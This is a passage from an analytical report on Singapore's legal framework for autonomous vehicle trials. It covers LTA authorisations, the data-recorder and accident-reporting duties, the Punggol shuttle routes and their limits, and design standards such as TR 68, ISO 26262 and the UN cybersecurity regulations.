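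Rule 16 requires the vehicle to be in good condition and its autonomous system to be "at all times functioning properly", so that they neither cause harm nor are likely to. The rule has no defence for a firm that took reasonable care, so the duty is strict. The meaning of "functioning properly" is less clear. Suppose a shuttle detects a child at the kerb, wrongly predicts that she will wait, and hits her. The operator could argue that no part had failed and the software ran as written. A prosecutor could reply that software that drives into a child is not functioning properly. The prosecutor has the better argument, because the rule is meant to prevent harm, but a court would have to decide.

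Rule 17 requires a data recorder, which must run even when a person is driving. It must record the time, the vehicle's position and speed, whether the vehicle is driving itself, each type of human override, sensor data and video. One camera must show the people inside, the steering wheel and part of the windscreen, while others face forwards and backwards. The operator must keep the data for three years and may not edit it. If LTA asks, the operator must send the data live.

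This should be enough to establish who was driving before a crash, though not always why the software acted as it did. The recorder has to log position and speed only twice a second, and at 40 km/h a shuttle travels about 5.6 metres between readings. The sensor data and video can fill some of that gap. The list does not expressly include the software's predictions or planned path, which an investigator would need in the case of the child at the kerb.

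The operator must keep separate records that allow a proper evaluation of the trial and show that everyone taking part complied with the conditions. It must retain these records for at least three years after the authorisation ends.

Rule 19 requires the operator to report any malfunction of the autonomous system, and any accident that causes death, injury or damage to property. LTA sets the deadline and the form of the report. The rule does not cover a near miss unless the system malfunctioned, which raises the uncertainty over rule 16 again. The operator must report other near misses only if LTA adds a condition requiring it.

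| Duty | Rule | Maximum fine, first conviction | Maximum fine, later convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get an authorisation before testing or use | 4 | S$2,000 | S$5,000 |
| Keep insurance in force | 14 | S$1,000 | S$2,000 |
| Keep the vehicle and its system in good order | 16 | S$2,000 | S$5,000 |
| Run the recorder, and keep and hand over its data | 17 | S$1,000 | S$2,000 |
| Leave the recorded data unedited | 17 | S$5,000 | S$5,000 |
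| Keep records of the trial or use | 18 | S$1,000 | S$2,000 |
| Report malfunctions and accidents | 19 | S$1,000 | S$2,000 |
| Submit vehicles for tests when LTA asks | 20 | S$1,000 | S$2,000 |

Parliament allowed fines of up to S$10,000, but the minister set none above S$5,000. The maximum fine for failing to report a crash is less than the S$1,600 a firm pays in annual road tax for one unregistered vehicle.

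Breaking a condition of an authorisation is not in itself an offence under the Rules, so the table has no row for it. If LTA requires a safety operator and a firm sends out a shuttle without one, LTA can suspend the authorisation, but no fine applies directly. Prosecutors might argue that the authorisation did not cover the trip and that rule 4 therefore applies. Making it an offence to break a safety condition would be simpler.

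### Changing, suspending and ending an authorisation

An operator that wants to change its conditions, for example to add a street, has to satisfy LTA that the change will not affect safe operation. LTA can ask for a demonstration, an inspection or more tests. When LTA wants to change a condition, rule 10 requires it to give written notice and allow the operator at least 14 days to respond.

That delay could be a problem after a dangerous incident. AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way to woman* (2026) reported that the near miss in Punggol happened on 5 November 2026. According to Chen, LTA had directed Grab to narrow its testing within two days. LTA could not have acted that quickly under rule 10, which has no exception for emergencies. Perhaps Grab agreed to the change, or an existing condition let LTA give such orders. LTA could also have used rule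 13, which allows it to suspend an authorisation "in whole or in part".

Rule 13 lets LTA suspend or cancel an authorisation when it thinks the trial is no longer in the public interest, when the operator breaks a condition or a rule, or when the operator is no longer "fit and proper". Before acting on the last ground, LTA must give the operator 14 days to respond, but on the others it can act as soon as it gives notice.

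Under rule 13(5), an operator may appeal to the minister once LTA has rejected its response and given it notice. Read literally, the rule gives no appeal to an operator that LTA suspends without inviting a response, though a court might read it more generously. If an operator appeals, the suspension stays in effect unless the minister allows the appeal.

LTA can also let an authorisation run out. Operators must apply for an extension at least six months before the end date, unless LTA accepts shorter notice. LTA can refuse "without giving reasons", and the Rules provide no appeal against a refusal.

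LTA can therefore stop a vehicle quickly but needs longer to change its conditions without the operator's agreement, which is the right priority for safety. In practice, LTA and operators seem to agree on many changes between themselves. After a ComfortDelGro shuttle hit a road divider in January 2026, the company paused its operations. Malay Mail (2026) reports that LTA and the company then revised the procedure for switching between automated and manual driving, and that the shuttles had to cover extra mileage before trials could resume. These changes may have been sensible, but outsiders cannot compare them with the original conditions.

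### Exemptions and older licences

The Rules make little use of the power to exempt AVs from other laws. Rule 21 exempts an unregistered AV from registration and registration taxes, and replaces ordinary road tax with special rates of S$30 a day or S$1,600 a year. A firm running an unregistered AV also avoids the levy on the permit normally required to register a vehicle.

Rule 21 does not remove a driver's duties, so a shuttle with nobody on board would probably need a further exemption, unless a court treated its remote operator as the driver. The construction rules are less of a problem, since section 6C allows trials despite them.

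Rule 3 excludes some older vehicles from the Rules. Before August 2017, a research vehicle could run on a special purpose licence under section 28A of the Road Traffic Act. If it did not meet the construction rules, LTA could also authorise it by a notice in the Gazette. For example, Singapore Statutes Online's *Road Traffic (Authorisation of Use) (No. 2) Notification 2017* (2017) allowed three vehicles, identified by chassis number, to run for two years in a mapped area if each had insurance and a valid special purpose licence. It is unclear from the notice whether the vehicles were autonomous.

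Rule 3 exempts any AV that already held a special purpose licence when the Rules began, for as long as that licence is valid. Firms therefore did not have to apply again in the middle of a trial. The new duties to record data and report accidents did not apply to those vehicles either, although LTA could attach conditions to their licences. New AV trials cannot qualify for the exemption, so rule 3 has probably lost its practical effect.

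### A delivery van, from application to the first day

Suppose a supermarket chain wants two self-driving vans to carry groceries from a warehouse to a shop for a year. FairPrice Group, a Singapore retailer, already uses an autonomous vehicle to move pallets between its warehouses in Joo Koon, and the Chinese firm Neolix has passed LTA testing for a delivery vehicle.

The chain and the software developer first agree that the chain will be the specified person. The chain draws the exact route and checks that no part of it uses a footpath, because a different law applies to footpaths. It can map the roads straight away if the vans are registered and a licensed driver drives them with the autonomous system turned off.

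It then emails LTA an application for a trial, with details of both vans and the developer's safety documents. The trial's objective might be to find out whether the vans can make the trip on time with few interventions by the safety driver. LTA's *Application Form for the Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) on Public Paths* gives some idea of the paperwork, although LTA uses a separate form for roads. In the paths form, LTA asks for a hazard analysis, operating procedures and an outline of the safety operators' training, and says the whole process takes about 12 weeks.

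The developer has no record from a similar service, so LTA puts the vans on the developmental track. They pass the first closed-track test. The chain buys insurance, and LTA issues a one-year authorisation that limits the vans to the mapped route between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., bans passengers, and requires a safety driver. If the chain has not registered the vans, it pays S$54 in fees and S$3,200 in road tax for the pair.

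On the first morning, staff check that the recorder works and that the insurance is in force. The recorder is already running when the safety driver drives the van out of the yard manually. The driver switches on the autonomous system on the approved route. At noon the lidar fails and the driver takes over. Although nobody is hurt, the chain must report the fault within LTA's deadline if it made the autonomous system malfunction. If the chain wants a second year, it must apply by the halfway point of the first, when it has only six months of results, unless LTA accepts a later application.

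### What the public can see

The duties to insure, record and report are set out in the Rules, which are public. The route, the hours and the safety driver in this example would be conditions in an authorisation. Rule 8 lets LTA decide the form of the authorisation, and the Rules do not require LTA to publish it. The minister has the power to make operators advertise a trial before it starts, but the Rules do not include this requirement. No authorisation letter for the Punggol shuttles appears to be public.

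LTA announces routes and some safeguards, and lists current trials on its website. In December 2026 it began publishing quarterly figures on distance, rides and incidents. But the announcements are not the legal documents that authorise the trials, so a resident who sees a shuttle on an unfamiliar street cannot look up whether it is allowed there.

The government has published the exact terms for a robot sweeper on footpaths, while the full terms for a shuttle carrying passengers on public roads remain private. Singapore Statutes Online's *Active Mobility (Chye Thiam Maintenance Pte Ltd — Exemption for Esplanade Park...)* (2025) names the cleaning company and the sweeper's model, includes maps and dates, caps the speed at 5 km/h, and states who may monitor the sweeper and when a person may take control.

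One reason for secrecy is that developers who see a test in advance might prepare only for that test. In its form for public paths, LTA requires applicants not to disclose any test requirements marked confidential, and warns of up to two years in prison under the Official Secrets Act. Secrecy also protects firms' trade secrets. Neither reason justifies hiding where a shuttle may go, at what hours, or whether someone must be on board, most of which anyone beside the road can already observe.

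Trials on public paths will no longer each need a published order once the new sandbox for those paths is in force. The public may then lose access to the terms for sweepers as well, unless the new regulations require LTA to publish its authorisations.

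## Limits on where and when a driverless vehicle may run

No authorisation for the Punggol shuttles appears to be public, so outsiders have to infer their limits from press releases and timetables. These show where the shuttles run, which may be a much smaller area than LTA allows or the software can handle.

### Permission, design and timetable

Three limits apply to a shuttle at once. LTA sets the legal limit by writing an area, hours or other conditions into the authorisation. The developer sets the operational design domain (ODD) of the automated driving system (ADS). The operator chooses the route and the timetable.

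Suppose LTA authorises a shuttle on all the main streets of one town from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. The shuttle's ODD covers those streets by day and night, in dry weather or light rain. The operator runs it around a single loop on weekdays from 9.30 a.m. to 5.30 p.m.

| Situation | Legal limit | ODD | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the loop at noon on a dry Monday | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| On the loop at 9 p.m. on a dry Monday | Outside | Inside | Outside |
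| On the loop at noon on Monday, in a downpour | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| On another main street at 6 p.m. on a dry Monday, without passengers | Inside | Inside | Outside |

At 9 p.m. the shuttle would probably drive well, but the operator would be breaking its conditions. At 6 p.m. on the other street, the operator would be testing lawfully. The downpour is the most worrying case, because the shuttle is on an approved road at an approved hour, with passengers expecting it. The ADS must detect that it has left its ODD and stop safely, or the safety operator must take over. LTA could forbid such a trip by making the ODD a condition of the authorisation, which the 2017 Rules allow. It is unclear whether LTA has done so in Punggol.

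Some limits presumably have little to do with safety. According to TheSmartLocal, a lifestyle website, ComfortDelGro offers assisted rides, for larger groups and people who need help, only on Mondays and Fridays.

### How the permitted area grew

Testing on public roads began in one-north. Chua told Parliament that research and small trials there go back to at least 2013. Another trial followed in 2014 under A*STAR, the state research agency. In 2015 the ministry signed agreements on trials with the port operator PSA and the agency that runs Sentosa.

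LTA made the one-north business district a testbed in 2016, and in 2019 it announced that it would expand the testbed to western Singapore. Despite the much larger area, the country had seen only five autonomous bus trials and one taxi trial by January 2024, according to MOT's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Questions on Roll-Out of Autonomous Buses and Taxis* (2024). Firms do not have the right to drive wherever they like in the testbed, since LTA still asks each applicant to propose an exact trial area. The testbed seems to be a region where LTA will consider trials.

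Punggol is in the north-east, well away from that testbed. Sun Xueling, senior minister of state for transport and a member of Parliament for the town, said Punggol came first because it is compact and has a diverse population (Kok, *First self-driving shuttles in Punggol to begin passenger service in 2026*). Grab adds that the town has mature roads and well-established travel patterns.

In March 2026 Siow told Parliament that "if all goes well" he would try AVs in other areas, perhaps Sentosa, Tuas and Mandai, provided companies and commuters were interested, according to Mothership's *Free autonomous shuttle services in Punggol open to public* (2026). Tuas is an industrial and port district, and Mandai has the zoo. MOT's *Automated & autonomous vehicles* explains that services there would carry workers and tourists. Sentosa's pilot is now due in early 2027, and LTA has mentioned Tengah,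 a newer housing town, as a place for similar shuttles.

LTA told the public in May 2026 that they would not find AVs on expressways "just yet". It is unclear whether LTA bans expressways in each authorisation or has not approved a route that includes one. The exclusion barely affects a town shuttle, but it would seriously handicap a robotaxi, since the quickest way across Singapore is usually by expressway.

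### Routes, hours and stages in Punggol

In September 2025 LTA announced three routes with four to seven stops each. The lengths and times below come from that plan, and the average speeds are calculated from them.

| Route | Operator | Length | Duration | Average speed | Main destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grab | 10 km | 35 minutes | 17 km/h | Polyclinic at Oasis Terraces, market at Punggol Plaza |
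| 2 | ComfortDelGro | 12 km | 55 minutes | 13 km/h | The same polyclinic and market, One Punggol, Punggol Coast Mall |
| 3 | Grab | 12 km | 40 minutes | 18 km/h | Punggol Coast station, hawker centre at One Punggol |

The averages include time spent at stops and red lights, so the shuttles must go faster than this between stops, but the averages do not show the top speed that LTA allows. LTA's announcements about the service in September 2025, March 2026 and July 2026 mention no limit for speed, rain or darkness. S&P Global reported before the public opening that the vehicles were gathering data on heavy rain and glare. This suggests the developers were still adapting their systems to local weather, but it does not show how much rain stops the service.

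Kok reported that Route 1 was planned to run from 9.30 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. When Grab opened the service to the public in April 2026, its shuttles ran until 5.30 p.m. and riders could also choose a 20-minute "Mini Route", according to MustShareNews' *Grab launches S’pore’s first autonomous public ride service in Punggol*. Grab may have chosen these hours, or LTA may have set them as a condition.

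The sun rises and sets at about seven o'clock all year in Singapore, so these passengers rode only in daylight. They also missed most of the rush hour, so the timetable does little for people who have to be at work by nine. Siow wants AVs to provide night services as well as more feeder routes, but daytime trips cannot show how the shuttles drive in the dark.

In the first phase of LTA's plan, before any passengers rode, engineers mapped the roads, calibrated the sensors and checked the AI models against local conditions, while the safety operators learned the routes. According to LTA, Grab's shuttles had driven more than 25,000 km autonomously by 27 February 2026, and about 740 people had ridden in them between the first invited rides in January and early March. Grab (2026) said the distance had reached about 90,000 km by late July.

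LTA's plan describes what happens in each stage but sets no numerical target for moving to the next, such as a minimum distance a fleet must drive or a maximum rate of safety operator takeovers before LTA lets more people ride. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the shuttles opened to the public in April because the results were good enough or because that was the scheduled date.

### From fixed loops to on-demand trips

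On the fixed routes, riders can get on and off only at set stops, in a set order. The on-demand service that LTA announced in July 2026 lets riders go directly between any two of Grab's stops. Grab planned to start with trial riders. According to its website, updated on 5 October, passengers could now book such trips, although the wider opening was still to come in early November. Grab also plans to add more stops, in consultation with LTA and residents.

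The stops stay the same at first, but the driving changes a good deal. Suppose the two routes have ten different stops between them. A single loop through them has ten legs, but if riders can choose any start and destination, there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible trips, and an eleventh stop adds 20 more. Many of these trips share streets, so the count overstates how much there is to check.

Counting the movements a vehicle must make at junctions is more useful. At an ordinary four-way junction, a vehicle can arrive from four directions and leave in any of three others, which gives twelve possible movements. A shuttle on a fixed loop may need only one of them, so if it passes once through each of 20 such junctions, it makes 20 of 240 possible movements. On-demand shuttles will probably need far more than 20, though not all 240. Some of the extra movements will be right turns, which cross oncoming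 traffic because Singapore drives on the left.

The existing record covers these new movements poorly. If Grab had split its 90,000 km evenly between its two full routes, its shuttles would have passed each point on them roughly 4,000 times. Even 4,000 passes without a failure would be useful but limited evidence, because a failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,300 would still be plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. For a right turn that was never on a route, the number of passes may be close to zero.

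Some of an ADS's abilities carry over from one turn to another. If it reliably detects pedestrians on one side of a junction, it will probably detect them on the other. But its sensors will view the crossing from a different angle, and the timing of the lights and the gaps in the traffic will also differ, so someone still needs to check the new turn.

LTA made the change because riders asked for it, although fewer than a third of those it surveyed lived in Punggol. The announcement does not mention extra tests for the new turns, though LTA may have required them. LTA can set limits for individual junctions, since it told Grab to stop testing at certain junctions after the near miss of 5 November. A public list of the junctions and turns it has approved would show residents how far testing has progressed.

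### What the limits do for safety

In 2024 Chee Hong Tat, then transport minister, argued for using AVs along fixed routes. India Seatrade News quoted him as saying that the risks "can be more carefully managed with lower vehicle speeds and time of use".

Limiting a shuttle's speed clearly makes it safer. A shuttle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but only about 5 metres from 20 km/h. The lower speed also gives the safety operator more time to act, which protects a child who steps into the road even if the automated driving system has misjudged her.

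Like a small fleet, limits on place and hours work mainly by reducing the number of encounters with other road users, not by making each one safer. The operators in Punggol chose routes for their usefulness, so the shuttles serve a polyclinic, a market and blocks of flats, where many old people and small children walk. Shuttles that avoid the rush hour still meet them. AsiaOne reported that the woman and child in the November near miss were at a crossing on a Thursday morning. Shuttles for workers in Tuas would probably meet fewer children, though they would meet more lorries.

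A small area also lets the developer get to know the roads. Grab says its vehicles learn every detail of an assigned route, including the traffic lights, zebra crossings and speed limits. This should prevent many errors, but a shuttle that relies on a detailed map can make mistakes when road works move a lane overnight. A small area is easier to supervise, too. Grab has a depot in Punggol, so its staff can reach a stranded shuttle quickly, and LTA's inspectors have only a few streets to study.

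The same familiarity makes the results harder to apply elsewhere. The 30 AVs approved for operation in Singapore drove about 189,300 km in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). Wong's *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (2026) attributes 123,000 km of this to Grab and 54,500 km to ComfortDelGro. These two companies, whose public services run only in Punggol, account for about 94% of the total, so the national record comes mostly from one compact town.

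Some of what LTA learns in Punggol should hold anywhere, such as how often a lidar fails or how well the brakes work. The Punggol results are a weaker guide to how the shuttle would handle Sentosa's crowds of tourists, and weaker still to how it would handle an expressway, where speeds are much higher and it cannot simply stop in its lane. The developers have experience from other cities, but those results may not carry over either.

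This is still a reasonable way to begin, because the alternative would be to expose the whole island to a new ADS at once. It works only if LTA treats each new district and each new time of day as untested. Before night services begin, for instance, the shuttles could drive their familiar routes after dark without passengers. If a problem then appeared, darkness would be the likely cause, because the shuttles would already have driven those streets by day.

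### Checking that a vehicle stays inside its limits

Companies commonly enforce limits on where a vehicle may run with a geofence, a boundary drawn on a digital map. Software repeatedly compares the vehicle's position with the boundary. If the vehicle is about to cross it, the software can reroute the vehicle, stop it safely or alert staff. An operator can run this check on board, and a regulator can repeat it later using the recorded data.

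The recorder that the 2017 Rules require is well suited to checking compliance with these limits, because it logs the vehicle's location and whether it was driving itself. LTA needs both facts because the Rules restrict only autonomous driving. A safety operator who manually drives a shuttle back to the depot along an unapproved street at 8 p.m. breaks no limit on autonomous use.

Weather limits are harder to check. The Rules do not require the recorder to log rainfall, so an inspector would have to judge from the video and sensor data whether a shower was too heavy. A measurable limit, such as a minimum distance at which the sensors must still detect a pedestrian, would be easier to enforce than one that mentioned only "heavy rain", which would be open to dispute.

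LTA promised real-time monitoring of all the Punggol shuttles during both the trial and the paid service, but did not specify who would do it. Grab has a command centre from which trained staff can monitor its fleet, and LTA can demand live data from any operator. LTA should run its own check, since an operator has little incentive to report that its shuttle strayed.

A government proposal from 2026 would also restrict AVs near protected sites, presumably for security. An AV films everything around it, and an attacker might take control of one remotely. A geofence could enforce this limit too, but a shuttle that stopped at the boundary might block the entrance to the site, so the software should plan a route that stays well away from it.

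### How many vehicles

None of these limits restricts the size of the fleet. Wong reports in the Business Times that in November 2026 Siow said there would be no cap on AV numbers, given the country's growing transport needs, and announced quarterly statistics on AVs. The shortage of drivers may soon spread from buses to taxis. In August Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said two-thirds of taxi drivers are already 60 or older, according to AsiaOne's *NDR 2026* (2026).

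Siow was presumably ruling out a national ceiling. LTA can still limit the number of vehicles in a particular authorisation.

Limiting how many vehicles run has different effects from limiting where they run. Fifty shuttles on two loops would produce a lot of evidence about a few junctions, and people living near those junctions would bear most of the risk. Five robotaxis allowed to drive anywhere would spread the risk across the island, but they might pass any given junction only a few times a year.

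A bigger fleet also provides evidence faster. The 24 passenger vehicles in Xinhua's figures drove about 183,600 km in nine months. At that pace they would take about four years to reach a million kilometres. Serious crashes are so rare that even that distance would give little evidence of how safe the vehicles are. Grab plans to expand from 10 vehicles to 50, which would speed up the collection of evidence considerably.

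Vehicles with the same software share its faults. A bad update can give fifty shuttles the same fault overnight, whereas fifty human drivers would make different mistakes at different times. A permanent national cap would be a crude protection because it would hold back good systems along with bad ones. It would be better for LTA to let each fleet grow in steps, with a period of good results on the same roads before each increase, and to require operators to try every update on a few vehicles first.

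Protecting drivers' incomes is another argument for a cap, besides safety. NTUC reports that labour members of Parliament have asked the government to monitor the earnings of taxi and private-hire drivers more closely. A cap set for this purpose would depend on the demand for rides and on how many drivers were retiring, regardless of how safe the vehicles were.

Congestion is another reason. In *Opening Speech by Minister for Transport Mr Chee Hong Tat*, Chee (2024) warned that gridlock can paralyse cities. Singapore already limits the number of ordinary vehicles through a quota of permits that owners bid for, but the 2017 Rules let a firm run an unregistered AV without one. Singapore's 30 AVs hardly affect traffic. If there were thousands, the government would have to include them in the quota or accept more vehicles on the roads than the quota was meant to allow.

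## Design and equipment standards for driverless vehicles

Limits on where and when a driverless shuttle can run reduce how often it encounters a child crossing the road, but whether it detects the child, brakes in time and records what happened depends on its design. The government can regulate design through a binding rule, a condition in one operator's authorisation, or a voluntary standard. Judging by the public record, Singapore relies mainly on the last of these, in the form of Technical Reference 68 (TR 68).

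### One binding equipment rule

A binding rule applies to every vehicle it covers, while a condition applies only to the operator whose authorisation contains it. Firms can ignore a voluntary standard unless a rule, condition or contract requires them to follow it.

| | Binding design rule | Condition in an authorisation | Voluntary standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The minister | LTA | Committees of experts from industry, research and government |
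| If a firm ignores it | A fine, and LTA can suspend the authorisation | LTA can suspend the authorisation | No direct penalty |
| Can the public read it? | Yes, online | Usually not, for vehicles on roads | Yes, in public libraries or by buying a copy |
| Example | The data recorder | Perhaps the amber beacon on Punggol's shuttles | TR 68 |

Ng told Parliament in 2017 that the sandbox rules could "set standards for the design of the AV equipment". The only binding equipment rule in the 2017 Rules is rule 17, which requires a data recorder with cameras. The text on Singapore Statutes Online does not require the takeover alert mentioned in section 6C, a minimum sensor range or a backup brake. Rule 16 requires the vehicle and its automated driving system (ADS) to work properly, but leaves the developer to decide how.

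Ordinary vehicles must comply with the *Road Traffic (Motor Vehicles, Construction and Use) Rules*, but section 6C allows authorised AVs to depart from them. LTA can set conditions in their place, since rule 9 lets it consider a vehicle's technical specifications. It could, for instance, require a backup brake or compliance with the whole of TR 68. It is unclear whether LTA has done either in Punggol.

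LTA could also make part of TR 68 compulsory without a new rule. Operators must keep the recorder's data in a digital format that LTA specifies, and LTA could specify a format from the part of TR 68 on data types and formats.

The minister will have similar powers over the design of sweepers and delivery robots on footpaths. Under Parliament's September 2026 bill, the minister can make different regulations for vehicles of different designs.

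### Who wrote TR 68

Enterprise Singapore, the national standards body, published TR 68 in January 2019 for vehicles at SAE Levels 4 and 5. Four working groups had written it over the previous year, with members from autonomous vehicle firms, research institutions, universities and government agencies. The Land Transport Authority (2019) called the work "an industry-led effort". The German inspection company TÜV SÜD had experts in three of the four groups, according to *TÜV SÜD involved in Singapore autonomous vehicle standards development*.

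Standards bodies often work this way, because the engineers who build a new technology know the most about it. But their employers also want standards that their own products can meet. An executive at Aptiv, which was developing AVs, said the company was happy to have contributed to TR 68 because it would help to commercialise AVs in Singapore. Enterprise Singapore hoped TR 68 would also create business for testing and certification firms.

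New working groups revised all four parts between March 2020 and July 2021. The revision added guidance on machine learning and software updates, according to a Land Transport Authority factsheet (2021). By then more than 200 enterprises had accessed the first edition. The revised edition has 430 pages.

TR 68 is still provisional. Enterprise Singapore (2026) classes technical references as "pre-standards", and in March 2026 it invited comments on a review of Parts 1 and 3. The review is meant to extend both parts to cover footpaths and the remote operation of vehicles. No newer edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

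### TR 68 part by part

Part 1 covers behaviour. A developer that follows it must show that the ADS interprets signs, markings and signals correctly and deals safely with other road users. The 2021 revision updated its guidance on how an AV should change lanes, overtake and approach pedestrian crossings.

Traffic rules sometimes conflict. If a broken-down lorry blocks a lane beside an unbroken white line, a shuttle that never crosses the line will be stuck until the lorry is moved. Singapore Standards eShop's *TR 68-1:2021* (2021) describes a proposed "rulebook" for such conflicts. It might let the shuttle cross the line at low speed once the oncoming lane is clear, because avoiding a collision matters more than obeying the marking. TR 68 proposes that the rulebook be developed and refined over time, so some of the work of ranking the rules was still to be done.

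Part 2 covers safety. The developer has to set safety goals for the whole vehicle and show that it meets them throughout its operational design domain (ODD). Singapore Standards eShop's *TR 68-2:2021* (2021) also lists competent staff and a quality management system for both the developer and the operator. The 2021 revision added guidance on writing rules in advance for how a vehicle responds when it detects a fault. For example, the rules might allow a shuttle to finish its trip at half speed if it loses a side camera but require it to stop if it loses its main lidar.

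Part 3 of TR 68 covers cybersecurity. The developer identifies the vehicle's "attack surfaces", the points where an attacker could get in, such as the mobile data link or the charging port. It then works out what an attacker could do from each one and tests the defences, as Singapore Standards eShop's *TR 68-3:2021* (2021) outlines. The 2021 revision provides for an independent third party to assess the vehicle. LTA's factsheet does not mention outside assessment for the other three parts.

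Part 4, the longest at 175 pages, covers data. Singapore Standards eShop's *TR 68-4:2021* (2021) lists the data's uses, including accident investigations and disputes over claims. A developer has to show that its vehicle records specified types of data in specified formats. If WeRide's and Pony.ai's systems both did this, an investigator could compare a crash on Route 1 with one on Route 2 without first converting the files. Part 4 does not cover data privacy or ownership.

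Singapore's aviation regulator, CAAS, also lists TR 68 as a reference in its *Guidance on use of autonomous vehicles at the airside* (2025), which covers vehicles that work around parked aircraft.

### A shuttle at a pedestrian crossing

Suppose a shuttle is approaching a zebra crossing at 40 km/h, and a woman is walking towards the kerb. The shuttle has to give way to people who are crossing, but she is not crossing yet, so the developer has to decide when the shuttle should start to slow down.

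If the shuttle reacts in half a second and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 36 metres to stop. At its current speed it covers that distance in 3.3 seconds, while she can walk about 4.5 metres. A developer that wants gentle stops therefore has to slow the shuttle for anyone within about 4.5 metres of its path who might be heading for the crossing, which will often include people who are only waiting for a friend. If the developer accepts hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, the shuttle can delay braking until it is 16 metres away and she is within 2 metres of its path. It will make fewer needless stops, but hard braking will jolt its elderly passengers and leave almost no margin for error in estimating her speed.

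Both designs comply with the basic rule if everything goes well. The problem also arises outside Singapore. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) examines two scenes under German traffic law. In one, a pedestrian walks straight onto a marked crossing. In the other, the pedestrian crosses the road just short of the marking, on the vehicle's side. The paper concludes that even scenes this simple require interpretation and leave some uncertainty about what the vehicle should do.

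Examiners and developers in Singapore have disagreed about such matters. Garcia Guerra, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Behaviour Description Database for AVs in Singapore*, compared Part 1 with the two handbooks that learner drivers study. They found it hard to spot gaps and conflicts by reading the rules alone, so they worked through specific traffic situations that had come up in assessments by CETRAN, the test centre. They proposed extra guidelines for these situations to close "the gap between assessors and developers on expected AV behaviour". They also suggested adding a set of reference situations to future editions. A picture of the woman at the kerb, with distances and speeds, would leave less room for argument than a general rule.

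Pedestrians also need to know what a driverless shuttle will do, since there is no driver to nod or wave them across. Part 1 covers communication with pedestrians through a vehicle's ordinary lights and horn, but not through new signalling equipment. A developer that wants a windscreen display to show pedestrians that the shuttle has detected them will find no design guidance there, and two firms could choose contradictory signals.

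### Sensors that break and sensors that misread

In its May 2026 consultation on the permanent law, the Ministry of Transport (MOT) also considers four international standards. Two of them cover accidental danger from the vehicle's own systems. ISO 26262 deals with danger caused by a fault in those systems, and ISO 21448 deals with danger that arises without a fault.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. For example, the developer should have foreseen that the front lidar could lose power as the shuttle nears the crossing, built in a check that detects the missing signal within a fraction of a second, and programmed the shuttle to use its cameras and radar to come to a stop. An examiner can test the design by unplugging the lidar.

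The standard grades each hazard from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous engineering. The grade depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver could keep control. A potentially fatal failure in a situation that arises on most trips gets a B if almost any driver could handle it, but a D if it would be difficult or impossible to control. Because a driverless vehicle has nobody on board to take over, developers should usually assume the worst rating for control. A part good enough for an ordinary car may therefore not be good enough for a driverless shuttle.

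ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a camera blinded by direct sunlight and radar "ghosts", where the radar reports an object that is not there. Suppose the lidar is working, but heavy spray from a bus hides the woman, and the software takes her for part of the spray without triggering a warning light. Fitting a new lidar of the same model would fix the power failure but would not prevent this mistake.

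To deal with the spray, the developer has to find the conditions that trigger the error. It can then add a sensor that copes with them, improve the software, or narrow the ODD so that the shuttle stops running in heavy rain. The hard part is finding triggers that nobody has thought of, because engineers can't list every scene on a street as they can list a shuttle's parts and the ways each might fail. Lam's *Autonomous Vehicles Programme in Singapore* lists false sensor triggers and unpredictable weather among the difficulties in an early Singapore trial, ST Engineering's Sentosa shuttle, which ended in 2019.

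A vehicle can also be dangerous when its sensors work correctly. If a shuttle's lidar detects a person but the developer has set the shuttle to brake too late, the fault lies in the behaviour the developer chose. Ploeg and colleagues treat this as a separate matter, which they call behavioural safety. They knew of no existing requirements for how a Level 4 vehicle should behave on complex city streets, and Part 1 of TR 68 supplies some.

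The 2017 Rules require an operator to report a near miss only after a malfunction. A broken lidar clearly counts as a malfunction, but a working lidar that misses a pedestrian in spray may not. A binding rule that covered both cases would remove the doubt.

### Cybersecurity and software updates in the UN regulations

UN Regulation 155 covers deliberate cyberattacks on vehicles. A manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it has a system for managing cyber risks, including those from its suppliers, and then that the particular vehicle is protected against them. For example, it would have to show how a shuttle would detect a false satellite signal broadcast to make it misjudge its position. After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor for new attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

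UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a controlled process for software updates, which includes working out whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. Approved software can carry an identification number, so an inspector can check what is installed. If a wireless update fails partway, the vehicle must restore the old version or end up in a safe state.

Both regulations rely on type approval of vehicles, which has also been proposed for the permanent law. They are designed for a manufacturer that controls the whole vehicle. In Punggol, however, one firm supplies a shuttle's ADS, another operates the fleet, and a third may have built the chassis. A certificate for the chassis does not show that the ADS is secure. Part 2 of TR 68 handles this better because it treats converted vehicles the same as those built from scratch. If Singapore adopts the UN regulations,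 it will have to specify which firm is responsible for the combined vehicle.

### Standards for AI decisions

Alex Yeo, a member of Parliament, asked the acting transport minister whether the government would enhance TR 68, or introduce formal standards for AI decision-making, before commercial AVs ran on the roads. In *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making*, Siow (2026) answered on 7 May that TR 68 "serves as guidelines" and was under review. He wrote that deployments would continue under the existing authorisations in the meantime. He did not promise a new standard or give a date for the revised TR 68.

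So no binding standard specifies how an ADS should make decisions. Instead, LTA judges the results through road tests. This is a reasonable starting point because modern driving software is hard to judge by inspection. An examiner could look through hand-written code for the line that makes the shuttle stop for a pedestrian, but in a trained neural network that behaviour is spread over millions of numbers that mean nothing individually.

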